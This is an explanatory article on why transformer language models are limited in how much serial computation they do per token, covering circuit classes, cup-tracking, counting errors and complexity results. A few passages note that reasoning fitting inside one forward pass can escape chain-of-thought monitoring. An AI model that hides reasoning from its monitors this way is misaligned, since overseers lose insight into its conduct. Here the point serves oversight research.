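# Why language models answer confidently when a problem needs more computation than they can do per token, and whether they can learn to notice

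## How much computation does a language model do before it writes each token?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and starts over. Tokens can be short words, parts of longer ones ("walk" and "ed" in "walked"), digits or punctuation marks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write this way.

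A language model does a limited amount of step-by-step computation before each token, however hard the question is. Some questions need more, and if the model answers one of them at once, the answer is a guess, though it usually reads like any other answer. The model can instead write out its working, run a program, or say that it has not worked the problem out. Researchers don't yet know how reliably models choose among these options.

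### The forward pass

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models follow the transformer design, in which each layer has two parts. The first part, attention, lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. It scores how relevant each earlier vector is to the current position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector that came in and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

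A forward pass is the computation that takes the text so far and produces the next token. That token is added to the text, and the next forward pass takes the extended text as input. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, this chain of thought also becomes part of the input to later passes. A one-pass answer is an answer with no reasoning text before it.

Longer texts take more computation. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so a text of N tokens needs on the order of N² comparisons, and each comparison takes about d multiplications, where d is the length of the vectors. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for these comparisons. The number of layers is fixed however long the text is, so the extra work is done in parallel at more positions and doesn't add sequential steps.

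The amount of computation a language model does before it writes each token does not depend on how hard the problem is. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, runs 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. The count is the same for a prompt that asks for an explanation of renewable energy and one that asks for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's three billion weights.

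Sikka and Sikka conclude from this constancy that a model cannot correctly carry out any task that takes more than about N²·d operations. That is fair for a single forward pass, but it goes too far as a claim about models, because every further token brings another forward pass, and a long enough answer can accumulate any amount of work. They reply that reasoning models can generate too few tokens to close the gap, but they offer this as an intuition and leave the analysis for later. For a quick answer, the order in which the work has to happen is a tighter constraint than the total amount of work.

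### Serial depth

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. For example, two people can add 3, 5, 2 and 7 by having one add 3 and 5 while the other adds 2 and 7, and then having either of them add 8 and 9. This takes three additions but only two rounds, so the serial depth is two. Adding n numbers always takes n − 1 additions, but pairing them up takes only about log2(n) rounds, since each round halves how many numbers are left. Adding a thousand numbers this way takes ten rounds, and adding a million takes twenty.

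A transformer is very good at this kind of parallel work but has a hard limit on how much serial work it can do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's arithmetic into gates with at most two inputs and look for the longest path through the gates that does not pass through anything a person could read. The length of that path is the opaque serial depth. In an ordinary language model the readable points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass. They care about this depth because people who monitor AI systems read the chain of thought, and reasoning that fits inside one pass does not have to appear there. They also note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve in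 reasonable time, such as planning under uncertainty.

The general formula for a transformer's depth, the number of steps it must do one after another, is O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text, D the length of the vectors, and O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The matrix multiplications in a layer add up about D products, which takes log D rounds of parallel addition. Attention adds up contributions from T positions, which takes log T rounds. The layers run one after another, so their depths add, which gives the factor of L.

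A language model can use the intermediate vectors it computed at earlier positions in the text, but each time it does, the computation moves up a layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps it can do in sequence before writing a token, however long the text is. To feed a result from the top layer back into the bottom one, the model has to write a token.

For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked the bounds out by hand:

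| Model | Layers | Upper bound for a text of T tokens | Upper bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens and contribute 169 rounds each, whatever the length of the text. The other four attend to the whole text and contribute 151 + 2 log2 T rounds each, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Reading in the tokens and choosing the next one adds 48. Lengthening the text from about 1,000 tokens to about 32,000 raises the total by 40 rounds, less than one percent.

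These figures are upper bounds, because each comes from one circuit that does the network's job, and a shallower circuit may exist. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a follow-up in 2026 that allows each gate to be any function of two 32-bit values instead of one of a short list of arithmetic operations. With that change, and some rearranging of the calculation, the bound for the same Gemma 3 1B drops to 1,954. Most of the rounds are also routine arithmetic rather than steps of reasoning. For example, multiplying a vector of 1,152 numbers by a set of weights and adding up the products counts as 12 rounds. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, Redwood Research traced 12,200 rounds to a normalisation routine that handles 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing learned in training.

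Redwood Research found that, across open models, depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. At recent rates of investment, that means depth doubles every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's count. Companies publish less about closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

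A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which raises the limit on computation per token but does not remove it. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes two open examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications per token. Some looped designs let a small learned gate decide how many passes each token gets, which would make the amount of computation depend on the input. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra but has limited its extent so that the reasoning stays legible. Raschka thinks the looping is likely but points out that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

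### How much of the depth models use

A model with many layers may not use them to build one step on another. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for signs that the Llama 3.1 and Qwen families of open models do. If a model solves a three-step problem in its layers, the later steps should happen in later layers, and harder problems should use deeper layers.

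They found neither. Around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, the change each layer makes to the running vector drops sharply. Skipping a layer in the second half still affects the next token, but it has little effect on what other layers compute and almost none on later tokens, so those layers seem to refine the current prediction rather than produce intermediate results. The influential layers were no deeper for harder problems, whether these were competition mathematics sorted by difficulty or questions sorted by how many facts they chain together. Csordás and colleagues also trained simple linear maps to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the smaller one's computation over more layers.

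In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) report similar results for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of layers doing substantive work stayed about constant across sizes and did not rise on harder tasks. Nor did it rise in versions trained to produce long chains of thought, which suggests that those versions reason better by writing more, not by doing more in each pass. The samples were small (ten problems for most tests, twenty for each difficulty level), and the researchers acknowledge that their measures are rough. For one model, one measure puts the end of substantive work at layer 1 on school arithmetic but at layer 20 or later on the other two tasks.

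Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, because averages over a whole answer could hide the effect of difficulty on depth. They used family stories that end just before a single missing word ("Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's…"), so the model has to work out the answer in one forward pass, and they varied the number of relationships to combine from two to ten. In several of the larger models, the right answer began to emerge a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. The pattern was clearer in models that they trained further on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, a 2025 study that removed layers and measured the damage, also found evidence that the upper half matters. Retrieval depended most on shallow layers, but reasoning depended on the middle and deep ones.

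The most direct evidence comes from testing how many steps a model can follow in one forward pass. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) gave models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and asked for the value of D. Thirteen pretrained models could follow between 1.4 and 3.6 lines with at least 80% accuracy. Qwen3-8B, choosing among three possible values, fell from 83.5% accuracy at three lines to 41.5% at five, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A 64-layer OLMo model could follow no more lines than a 32-layer model from the same family.

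Training an add-on of only 65,537 numbers at one layer of Qwen3-8B, with every original weight left unchanged, raised accuracy on 24-line programs from 15.5% to 99%. A version trained on longer programs reached 50 lines. The original layers do the extra computation. With the add-on, the middle layers keep passing along information about which chain each line belongs to, and it reaches line sixteen by layer 22, whereas without the add-on it gets only as far as line four. Looping alone did not produce this improvement in the looped model Ouro-1.4B, which followed about two lines after three loops and still about two after five. With an add-on, it followed 60 lines after four loops.

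The add-on serves one narrow task, and accuracy on 24 lines fell to 76.5% when the two chains were interleaved. Still, the result separates two explanations that look alike from outside: the network has too few layers for the problem, or training has not led it to use the layers it has. The depth bounds address only the first, because they describe expressivity, which is what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. An unmodified model that loses track at line five is far below those bounds, so the second explanation applies. The practical limit on a one-pass answer can therefore be far below the theoretical one.

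### Depth, communication and the length of the answer

Serial depth per token is often confused with other limits, such as how much information can move between positions. In Gemma 3 1B, attention delivers 1,024 numbers to a position at each layer, however many tokens it draws on. If the answer depends on exact details from thousands of tokens, those details have to fit into those numbers. A model can therefore have more than enough layers and still fail because the facts it needs never reach the same position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the length of the running vector is also a bottleneck, because the later layers work independently and need all their material in it at once. A written token carries far less information. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 (2^18) entries, so each token carries at most 18 bits back to the first layer.

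The other limit is the number of tokens the model may write. Developers cap it, users ask for short answers, and every token costs money and takes time. Even a task made entirely of easy steps can be impossible to finish if it has more steps than the token limit allows. When the model is told to reply with a single number, it can't write out any steps and has to work out the answer in one pass.

Writing out intermediate results helps when a model has too few layers to solve a problem in the computation for one token, but it doesn't help a model that has already used up its tokens.

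### Confidence and abstention

A forward pass always gives a probability for every possible next token, even if the problem needs more computation than the layers can do. Those probabilities are one measure of how sure the model is. Another is its stated confidence, which it expresses in words or as a number, as in "I'm 90% sure". The two can differ because the model writes the sentence about its confidence token by token, like any other sentence.

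Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. For example, a model that cannot work out which of five options is correct, and assigns each a 20% probability, is perfectly calibrated. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer has not been worked out.

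For example, suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. A prompt lists a hundred swaps, starting with first and third, then second and fifth, then third and fourth. The problem is to find where the ball ends up.

If the model has to answer immediately, its layers must combine all hundred swaps before it writes the first word of the answer. In principle they could combine them in pairs, like the additions above, in seven rounds. But a network will only do this if it has learned to in training, and longer lists need more rounds while the number of layers stays fixed. The general problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, and theorists believe that no fixed number of layers can solve it for lists of every length. A model that has failed to track the ball still assigns a probability to each position, and it might answer that the ball is under the fourth cup because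 that position got the highest. A blind guess would be right one time in five, but the reader can't tell from the answer whether it was a guess.

When the same model works step by step, it writes that the first swap moves the ball to third place, the second leaves it there, and the third moves it to fourth. Each written position comes back as input, so the next forward pass only has to look up one position and apply one swap. With a hundred swaps, if each step were right 99.9% of the time and no mistake ever cancelled another, the final answer would be right about 90% of the time. With a million swaps, the model would run out of tokens before it finished.

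## Which problems provably do not fit in a fixed number of layers?

Theorists study what a fixed number of layers can do by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth, which is the same as serial depth, is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists ask how fast size and depth must grow as the inputs get longer.

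### From AC0 to P

The four relevant classes of problem all use circuits of polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates is at most a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵. The classes differ mainly in the depth of the circuits and the gates they allow.

AC0 circuits have constant depth, but their AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Checking whether a list contains a repeated entry is in AC0, because a circuit can compare every pair of entries at the same time and feed the results into one large OR gate. A list of a thousand entries has 499,500 pairs, but the depth of the circuit doesn't grow with the length of the list.

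AC0 circuits can't compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in their input is odd. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites Håstad's 1986 proof that a circuit of depth h needs a number of gates exponential in the (h − 1)th root of the input length to compute parity, which for any fixed depth grows faster than any polynomial.

TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding extra inputs that are always 0 or always 1 can turn a majority gate into one that tests for at least k ones, for any k. A circuit can then compute parity easily by testing for at least one, at least two and so on up to n, all in parallel. The count is odd if, for some odd k, there are at least k ones but not k + 1. Circuits in TC0 can also add up long lists of numbers, multiply and divide.

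NC1 circuits again use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of n. Two-input gates can compute majority in logarithmic depth, so NC1 contains TC0. One problem in NC1 is evaluating a long formula made of ANDs, ORs and brackets. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, however serial the work is. One problem in P is computing a circuit's output from its description, where each gate may need the output of the one before it.

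Each of these classes contains the ones before it. AC0 is smaller than TC0 because parity is in TC0 but not in AC0, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even smaller than P.

### Where transformers belong

The first results assumed hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Under this assumption, Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity, or check that several kinds of brackets match, for inputs of every length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) traces the later work, including a 2022 proof by Hao, Angluin and Frank that AC0 circuits can simulate every transformer with hard attention. This explains the failure on parity, because AC0 circuits cannot compute it.

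Real attention takes averages, which makes it stronger. A head that gives equal weight to the whole text can find what share of the tokens are 1s, which AC0 circuits can't do exactly. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) therefore studied saturated attention, which splits its weight evenly among all the positions tied for the highest score, and proved that TC0 circuits can simulate it.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal extended the bound to the softmax attention that language models use, assuming log precision, which means that for a text of n tokens the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n. This assumption is realistic, since log2 n is about 20 for a million tokens and current models typically compute with 16 or 32 bits whatever the length. David Chiang relaxed this assumption further in 2024, allowing the number of bits to grow polynomially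 with n. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width, the length of its vectors, grows polynomially with n.

The argument for log precision goes roughly as follows:

1. Write every number in the network with about log n bits. A vector has a fixed number of entries, so everything the network holds at one position fits into c·log n bits, for some constant c.
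2. Replace every calculation that involves a single position with a lookup table. There are 2^(c·log n) = n^c different strings of c·log n bits, so the table has polynomially many rows, and a circuit can check all the rows at once. This takes care of turning tokens into vectors, the feed-forward network and the steps that rescale a vector.
3. Do the same for attention scores. A score depends on two positions, which is still only a multiple of log n bits. The circuit has one copy of the table for each of the n² pairs of positions, and the copies all work in parallel.
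4. Add up the results. Attention needs sums over the whole text, first to make the weights add up to one and then to take the weighted average. No lookup table of polynomial size covers the whole text, but majority gates can add n numbers in a constant number of rounds, starting by counting the 1s in each binary column.
5. Repeat for every layer. If one layer takes r rounds, L layers take r × L. Neither number depends on n, so the whole forward pass has constant depth.

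The bound on depth from Brown-Cohen and colleagues grows with the length of the text only because their gates have at most two inputs.

The circuits in this proof are too large to build. One vector in Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, so a complete lookup table for it would need 2^18,432 rows. For a fixed network, the proof only requires the table to grow polynomially as the text gets longer, so it is hard to draw conclusions from it about any particular length.

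### Why five cups are enough

Following the ball under the five cups through a long list of moves is a case of composing rearrangements of five objects, a problem David Barrington showed in the 1980s to be NC1-complete. That means it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be rewritten as an instance of it.

The rewriting makes the moves act like logic gates. Move A shifts every cup one place to the right, with the fifth going to first place. Move B sends the cup in first place to third, third to fifth, fifth to fourth, fourth to second and second to first. If you do A, do B, undo A and then undo B, the ball goes from first place to second, back to first, then to fifth, and ends in third.

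If A is off instead, doing and undoing it both leave the cups alone, so B and its reversal cancel and the ball ends where it started. The same happens if B is off. The ball therefore ends in a different place only if A and B are both on, which makes the four moves an AND gate.

Together, the four moves make a cycle through all five places (first to third, third to second, second to fifth, fifth to fourth, fourth to first), so they can serve as A or B in a larger gate once the places are relabelled. A NOT gate takes one more move, which undoes the cycle if it happened and starts one if it didn't. Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log2 n becomes a list of about 4^(log2 n) = n² moves. For a circuit ten levels deep, that is about a million moves. A five-cycle moves every cup, so one ball is enough to read off the answer. Each move in the list depends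 on only one bit of the original input, so the rewriting takes hardly any computation.

If some transformer could follow five cups through lists of every length, constant-depth circuits with majority gates (TC0) could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists think they differ. If they do, every transformer with a fixed number of layers, whatever its weights, will get some lists wrong at every length beyond a certain point. Lists that swap only two cups at a time are just as hard, because four swaps can make any five-cycle.

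The trick needs at least five cups, although a person keeping track with a pencil would find five almost as easy as four. With four or fewer, nesting the trick a few times always brings every cup back to where it started, so the gates stop working. Circuits in TC0 can follow four cups through lists of any length.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm

A network can overcome this obstacle if its number of layers grows slowly with the length of the list. It can then combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so doubling the list adds only one more round. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that this works in a fairly realistic model of a transformer, for five cups and for every regular language. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading the input once, such as balanced brackets nested at most three deep.

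The construction takes 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers for inputs of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, a 32-layer model can handle lists of up to 64 moves and an 80-layer model lists of up to about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which result from not rounding up the logarithm.) A second version uses the same weights at every length. It runs one block of eight layers about log2 n times and then nine final layers, much as a looped transformer would. The number of loops would have to grow with the length of the input. A model that always loops four times has constant depth and remains in TC0.

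The paper proves a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network of points and arrows has a path from one point to another. Following a long chain of logical inferences has the same form. The transformer first marks every pair of points that an arrow connects directly, then every pair with a path of at most two steps, then four, then eight. This takes 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers can handle up to 128 points and 80 layers up to about 2.1 billion. The paper describes the limits at 80 layers as practically unbounded, but the construction also needs n³ filler tokens to hold intermediate results. It would need about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so memory would run out long before the number of layers became the limit.

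To find out whether transformers learn such solutions in training, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small ones from scratch on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 moves, each a rearrangement of five objects. After each move, the model had to give the combined effect of all the moves so far. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they took the best model from several training runs and measured how far into a list it stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line d = 4.8·log2 n − 15.8 well (r² = 0.93), where d is the number of layers and n is the number of moves. On this fit, doubling the number of moves requires about five more layers, close to the four in the construction, and 24 layers are enough for a little over 300 moves. Width helped much less, and with six layers, doubling the length of the vectors added only about seven moves.

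A transformer with logarithmically many layers still cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits or solve the other hardest problems in P, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists expect. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) builds on results like this to argue that physical simulation, sequential decision-making and some mathematical reasoning are inherently serial, and that developers will have to scale up serial as well as parallel computation to make progress on them. This seems right for the worst cases of those tasks, but the argument depends on similar unproved conjectures and leaves open how often the cases people care about have shortcuts.

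### What the theorems mean for an actual model

The TC0 bound doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails. A big enough network with a fixed number of layers can handle all lists up to some length, even if only by storing the answers. The formulas for logarithmic depth are more specific, but they only give a number of layers that is sufficient. They show that some 32-layer network can follow 64 moves, and the proof doesn't rule out another 32-layer network following many more. For 24 layers, the formula guarantees only 16 moves, far fewer than the trained 24-layer networks followed.

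An impossibility theorem of this kind also guarantees only that a model fails on some inputs, which could be a few contrived lists. For five cups, though, typical lists are about as hard as the worst ones. One can disguise any list of rearrangements by inserting a random rearrangement after each move and undoing it at the start of the next. The disguised list looks completely random, and the original result can be recovered from its result. A network that was right on two thirds of random lists could therefore solve every list, with high probability, by taking the majority answer across several disguises.

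A model also may not learn everything its architecture can express. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers only on rearrangements, and those models came close to the theoretical pattern. Models trained on ordinary text do far worse on related tasks, such as the short programs that Jin and colleagues gave them. The TC0 bound is therefore a poor explanation when a chatbot with dozens of layers loses track of a ball after five or six swaps.

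The theorems concern whether the model's most probable token is correct. They do not address the model's confidence, meaning how probable that token is. They also apply only to a single forward pass, and a model that writes out enough intermediate results can solve problems that a single pass cannot.

### Which assumptions still hold

Several of these limits depend on conjectures, and AI systems settled a number of conjectures in this part of computer science in autumn 2026.

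| Limit | Unproved assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention cannot compute parity at every length | None | Proved |
| A forward pass with log precision stays within TC0 | None | Proved |
| A fixed number of layers cannot follow five cups at every length | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Assumption open |
| A fixed number of layers cannot decide connectivity in graphs of every size | TC0 ≠ NC1 is enough | Assumption open |
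| Exact attention takes close to n² steps | First the strong exponential time hypothesis, now the orthogonal vectors hypothesis | First assumption false, second open |

On 10 August 2026, the entry *TC0 wires* in an online catalogue of open problems still listed TC0 versus NC1 as open, and a proof was far away. The best lower bound, from 1997, is that a circuit of depth d with majority gates needs about n^(1 + c^−d) wires to compute parity, where c is about 2.41. For a million inputs and depth five, that is only about 19% more wires than inputs. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, holding for every c above 1, would prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. A known obstacle is that TC0 circuits can compute functions that appear random. Many standard methods of proving lower bounds would also give a way to tell such functions from truly random ones,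 which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

AI systems have since proved lower bounds that had seemed out of reach. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes the ones from late November, including VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP) and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. He now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to derive a consequence of OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper, that Boolean circuits that look for repeated entries must grow slightly faster than their input. But looking for repeated entries is in AC0, so this cannot separate TC0 from NC1. The other results don't separate them either, and no proof of a separation seems to have appeared by early December.

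Proving that TC0 and NC1 differ would make the result about five cups unconditional. If they were proved equal, the result would lose its basis, but current models would be no better at following cups. Equality looks unlikely, but a conjecture can guide research for decades, as the exponential time hypothesis has, and still turn out to be false.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

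The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a given list is met. Each condition involves three variables and can be met in any of three ways, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

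In late October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published AI-generated proofs that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false, both formalised in Lean. Their algorithms solve k-SAT, in which each condition has k variables, in about 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) steps for every fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared a month later.

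The new algorithms also refute the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which states that for every ε above zero, there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH were true, then with ε = 0.5 there would be a k for which 2^(n/2) steps are not enough. But for every k, the new algorithms take fewer than 2^(n/2) steps once n is large enough. SETH also implies ETH, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so refuting ETH was already enough to refute SETH.

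The gain in speed is small. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O and using base-2 logarithms, the algorithm multiplies the exponent by log log n/√log n, which is about 0.97 for a million variables. Fortnow adds that the method brings nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting them as 3-SAT takes too many variables. The algorithm also does not refute a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, which rules out satisfiability algorithms that take 2^(L^0.99) steps on inputs of length L, or have any other power of L below 1 in the exponent. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old ETH-based results still follow from this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form.

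The TC0 results don't depend on either hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect them. It affects separate research on whether attention has to compare all pairs of tokens. Several papers had proved that, if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute attention exactly, or even to high accuracy, in substantially fewer than n² steps. These are bounds on the total amount of computation, not on serial depth.

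The orthogonal vectors problem connected the two parts of the proofs. The problem is to decide, given two sets of n vectors of 0s and 1s, whether some vector from the first set and some vector from the second have no 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps.

The first part connects this problem to satisfiability. It splits the n variables of a k-SAT problem into two halves, lists every assignment to each half, and turns each assignment into a vector with a 1 for every condition that it leaves unmet. If a vector from one half and a vector from the other have no 1 in the same position, their two assignments together meet every condition. Each half has N = 2^(n/2) assignments, so comparing all N² pairs takes about 2^n steps, and a substantially faster way to find such a pair would refute SETH. The second part turns the vectors from one half into attention queries and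 those from the other into keys, so that a fast algorithm for attention would also find the pair.

The refutation of SETH breaks only the first part of the argument. According to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), the bounds on attention hold directly if orthogonal vectors is hard, so they no longer need SETH. But SETH was the main reason to believe that orthogonal vectors is hard. Chukhin explains that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for k-SAT, but the new algorithms for k-SAT are not known to give a fast one for orthogonal vectors. When the vectors have c·log n entries, the best known method still takes n^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps, which gets closer to n² as c grows.

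Chukhin also proves part of the conjecture outright. For somewhat longer vectors, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least n^(2−ε) gates, for any ε above zero. Ordinary computers are not restricted to constant depth, so a much faster exact method for attention may still exist.

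## Why do models miscount?

Models get counts wrong on lists of a dozen words. The limit on depth can't be the reason, because counting and parity are both in TC0, the class that contains everything a forward pass can compute.

Transformers may not be able to do every task in TC0, but other proofs show more directly what they can do. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that they can check any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the square of the number of c's. Researchers have also constructed transformers that compute parity, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers trained in the usual way consistently struggle to learn it on long inputs.

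### Averages instead of totals

An attention head computes an average, not a total. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token and picks up a 1 from each letter a and a 0 from everything else. If 10 of 100 tokens are a's, the result is 0.10, and one more a would raise it by 0.01. If 1,000 of 10,000 tokens are a's, the result is also 0.10, but one more a would raise it by only 0.0001.

To turn the average back into a count, the model needs to know how long the text is. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by comparing a text with the same text written out twice. Every count doubles but every average stays the same, so a transformer with no information about position would give the same answer for both. Real models have this information, which removes the obstacle.

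The model also needs enough numerical precision to tell close values apart. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.10 and 0.11 are twenty steps apart, but 0.10 and 0.1001 round to the same number. A network can get around this limit by spreading a count over several entries of a vector, but it has to learn to do so.

A head can also attend only to the tokens it is counting. If the last token is an a and the text contains c of them, each gets a weight of about 1/c. The network can mark the last position and read off its weight, and the feed-forward part must then convert 1/c into c. This is easy for small counts, because 1/10 and 1/11 differ by about 0.009. But 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by only about 0.000001, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that the feed-forward network must get wider in proportion to the length of the text to distinguish such values.

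### More kinds of token than dimensions

A model can count more simply if its vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Each token gets its own entry, and attention averages the vectors of the whole text. The result is a histogram from which the network can read any count.

When the vectors have fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, the tokens have to share entries. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1) and c is (0.6, 0.8). Five c's add up to (3, 4), the same as three a's plus four b's. When the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of entries, there are always texts of n tokens on which the histogram method is off by at least some multiple of √n. Gemma 3 1B's vocabulary has over 200 times as many tokens as its vectors have entries, so the tokens can't each have their own entry.

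Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for any number of layers. They take the two tokens with the most similar vectors and compare N copies of the first with N copies of the second, each followed by a single copy of the first. The counts differ by N but the inputs look almost alike, so the network must magnify a tiny difference. For some text of this kind, the error is at least

N/2 − (H·K1·K2)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1),

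where H is the number of attention heads, K1 and K2 limit how much the attention and feed-forward parts can magnify a difference, L is the number of layers, R is the maximum length of an input vector, m is the size of the vocabulary and d is the number of entries.

This bound is very weak for real models. For a model with Gemma 3 1B's vocabulary, vector size and 26 layers, an R of 1 and only twofold magnification per layer, it allows perfect counting up to about 12 billion tokens. The bound shows that some part of the network has to grow with the length of the text, but it can't explain why a model miscounts a short list.

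Counting the most common token is harder when the model isn't told which token it is. In a one-layer network, information about the first half of the text can reach the end only through attention. If neither half contains a repeat, the highest count is 2 when the halves share a token and 1 when they don't. To tell these cases apart, the network has to pass along what amounts to a full list of the tokens in the first half. The proof does not extend to networks with several layers, which can spread the work over many positions.

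Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 entries to count how often each token appeared in random sequences. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Longer vectors delayed this, as did more layers and heads. The paper describes a sharp transition where the vocabulary size exceeds the vector length, but the results seem to show a steady decline that reaches guessing level at a somewhat larger vocabulary. A network trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed as soon as the test sequences got longer, even with the same vocabulary.

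They also asked four open models with two to four billion weights for an immediate count. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B got much worse as the sequences grew, while Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini declined far less. The paper attributes this difference to the code, mathematics and logic in Qwen's and Phi's training data. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

### Functions that depend on every token

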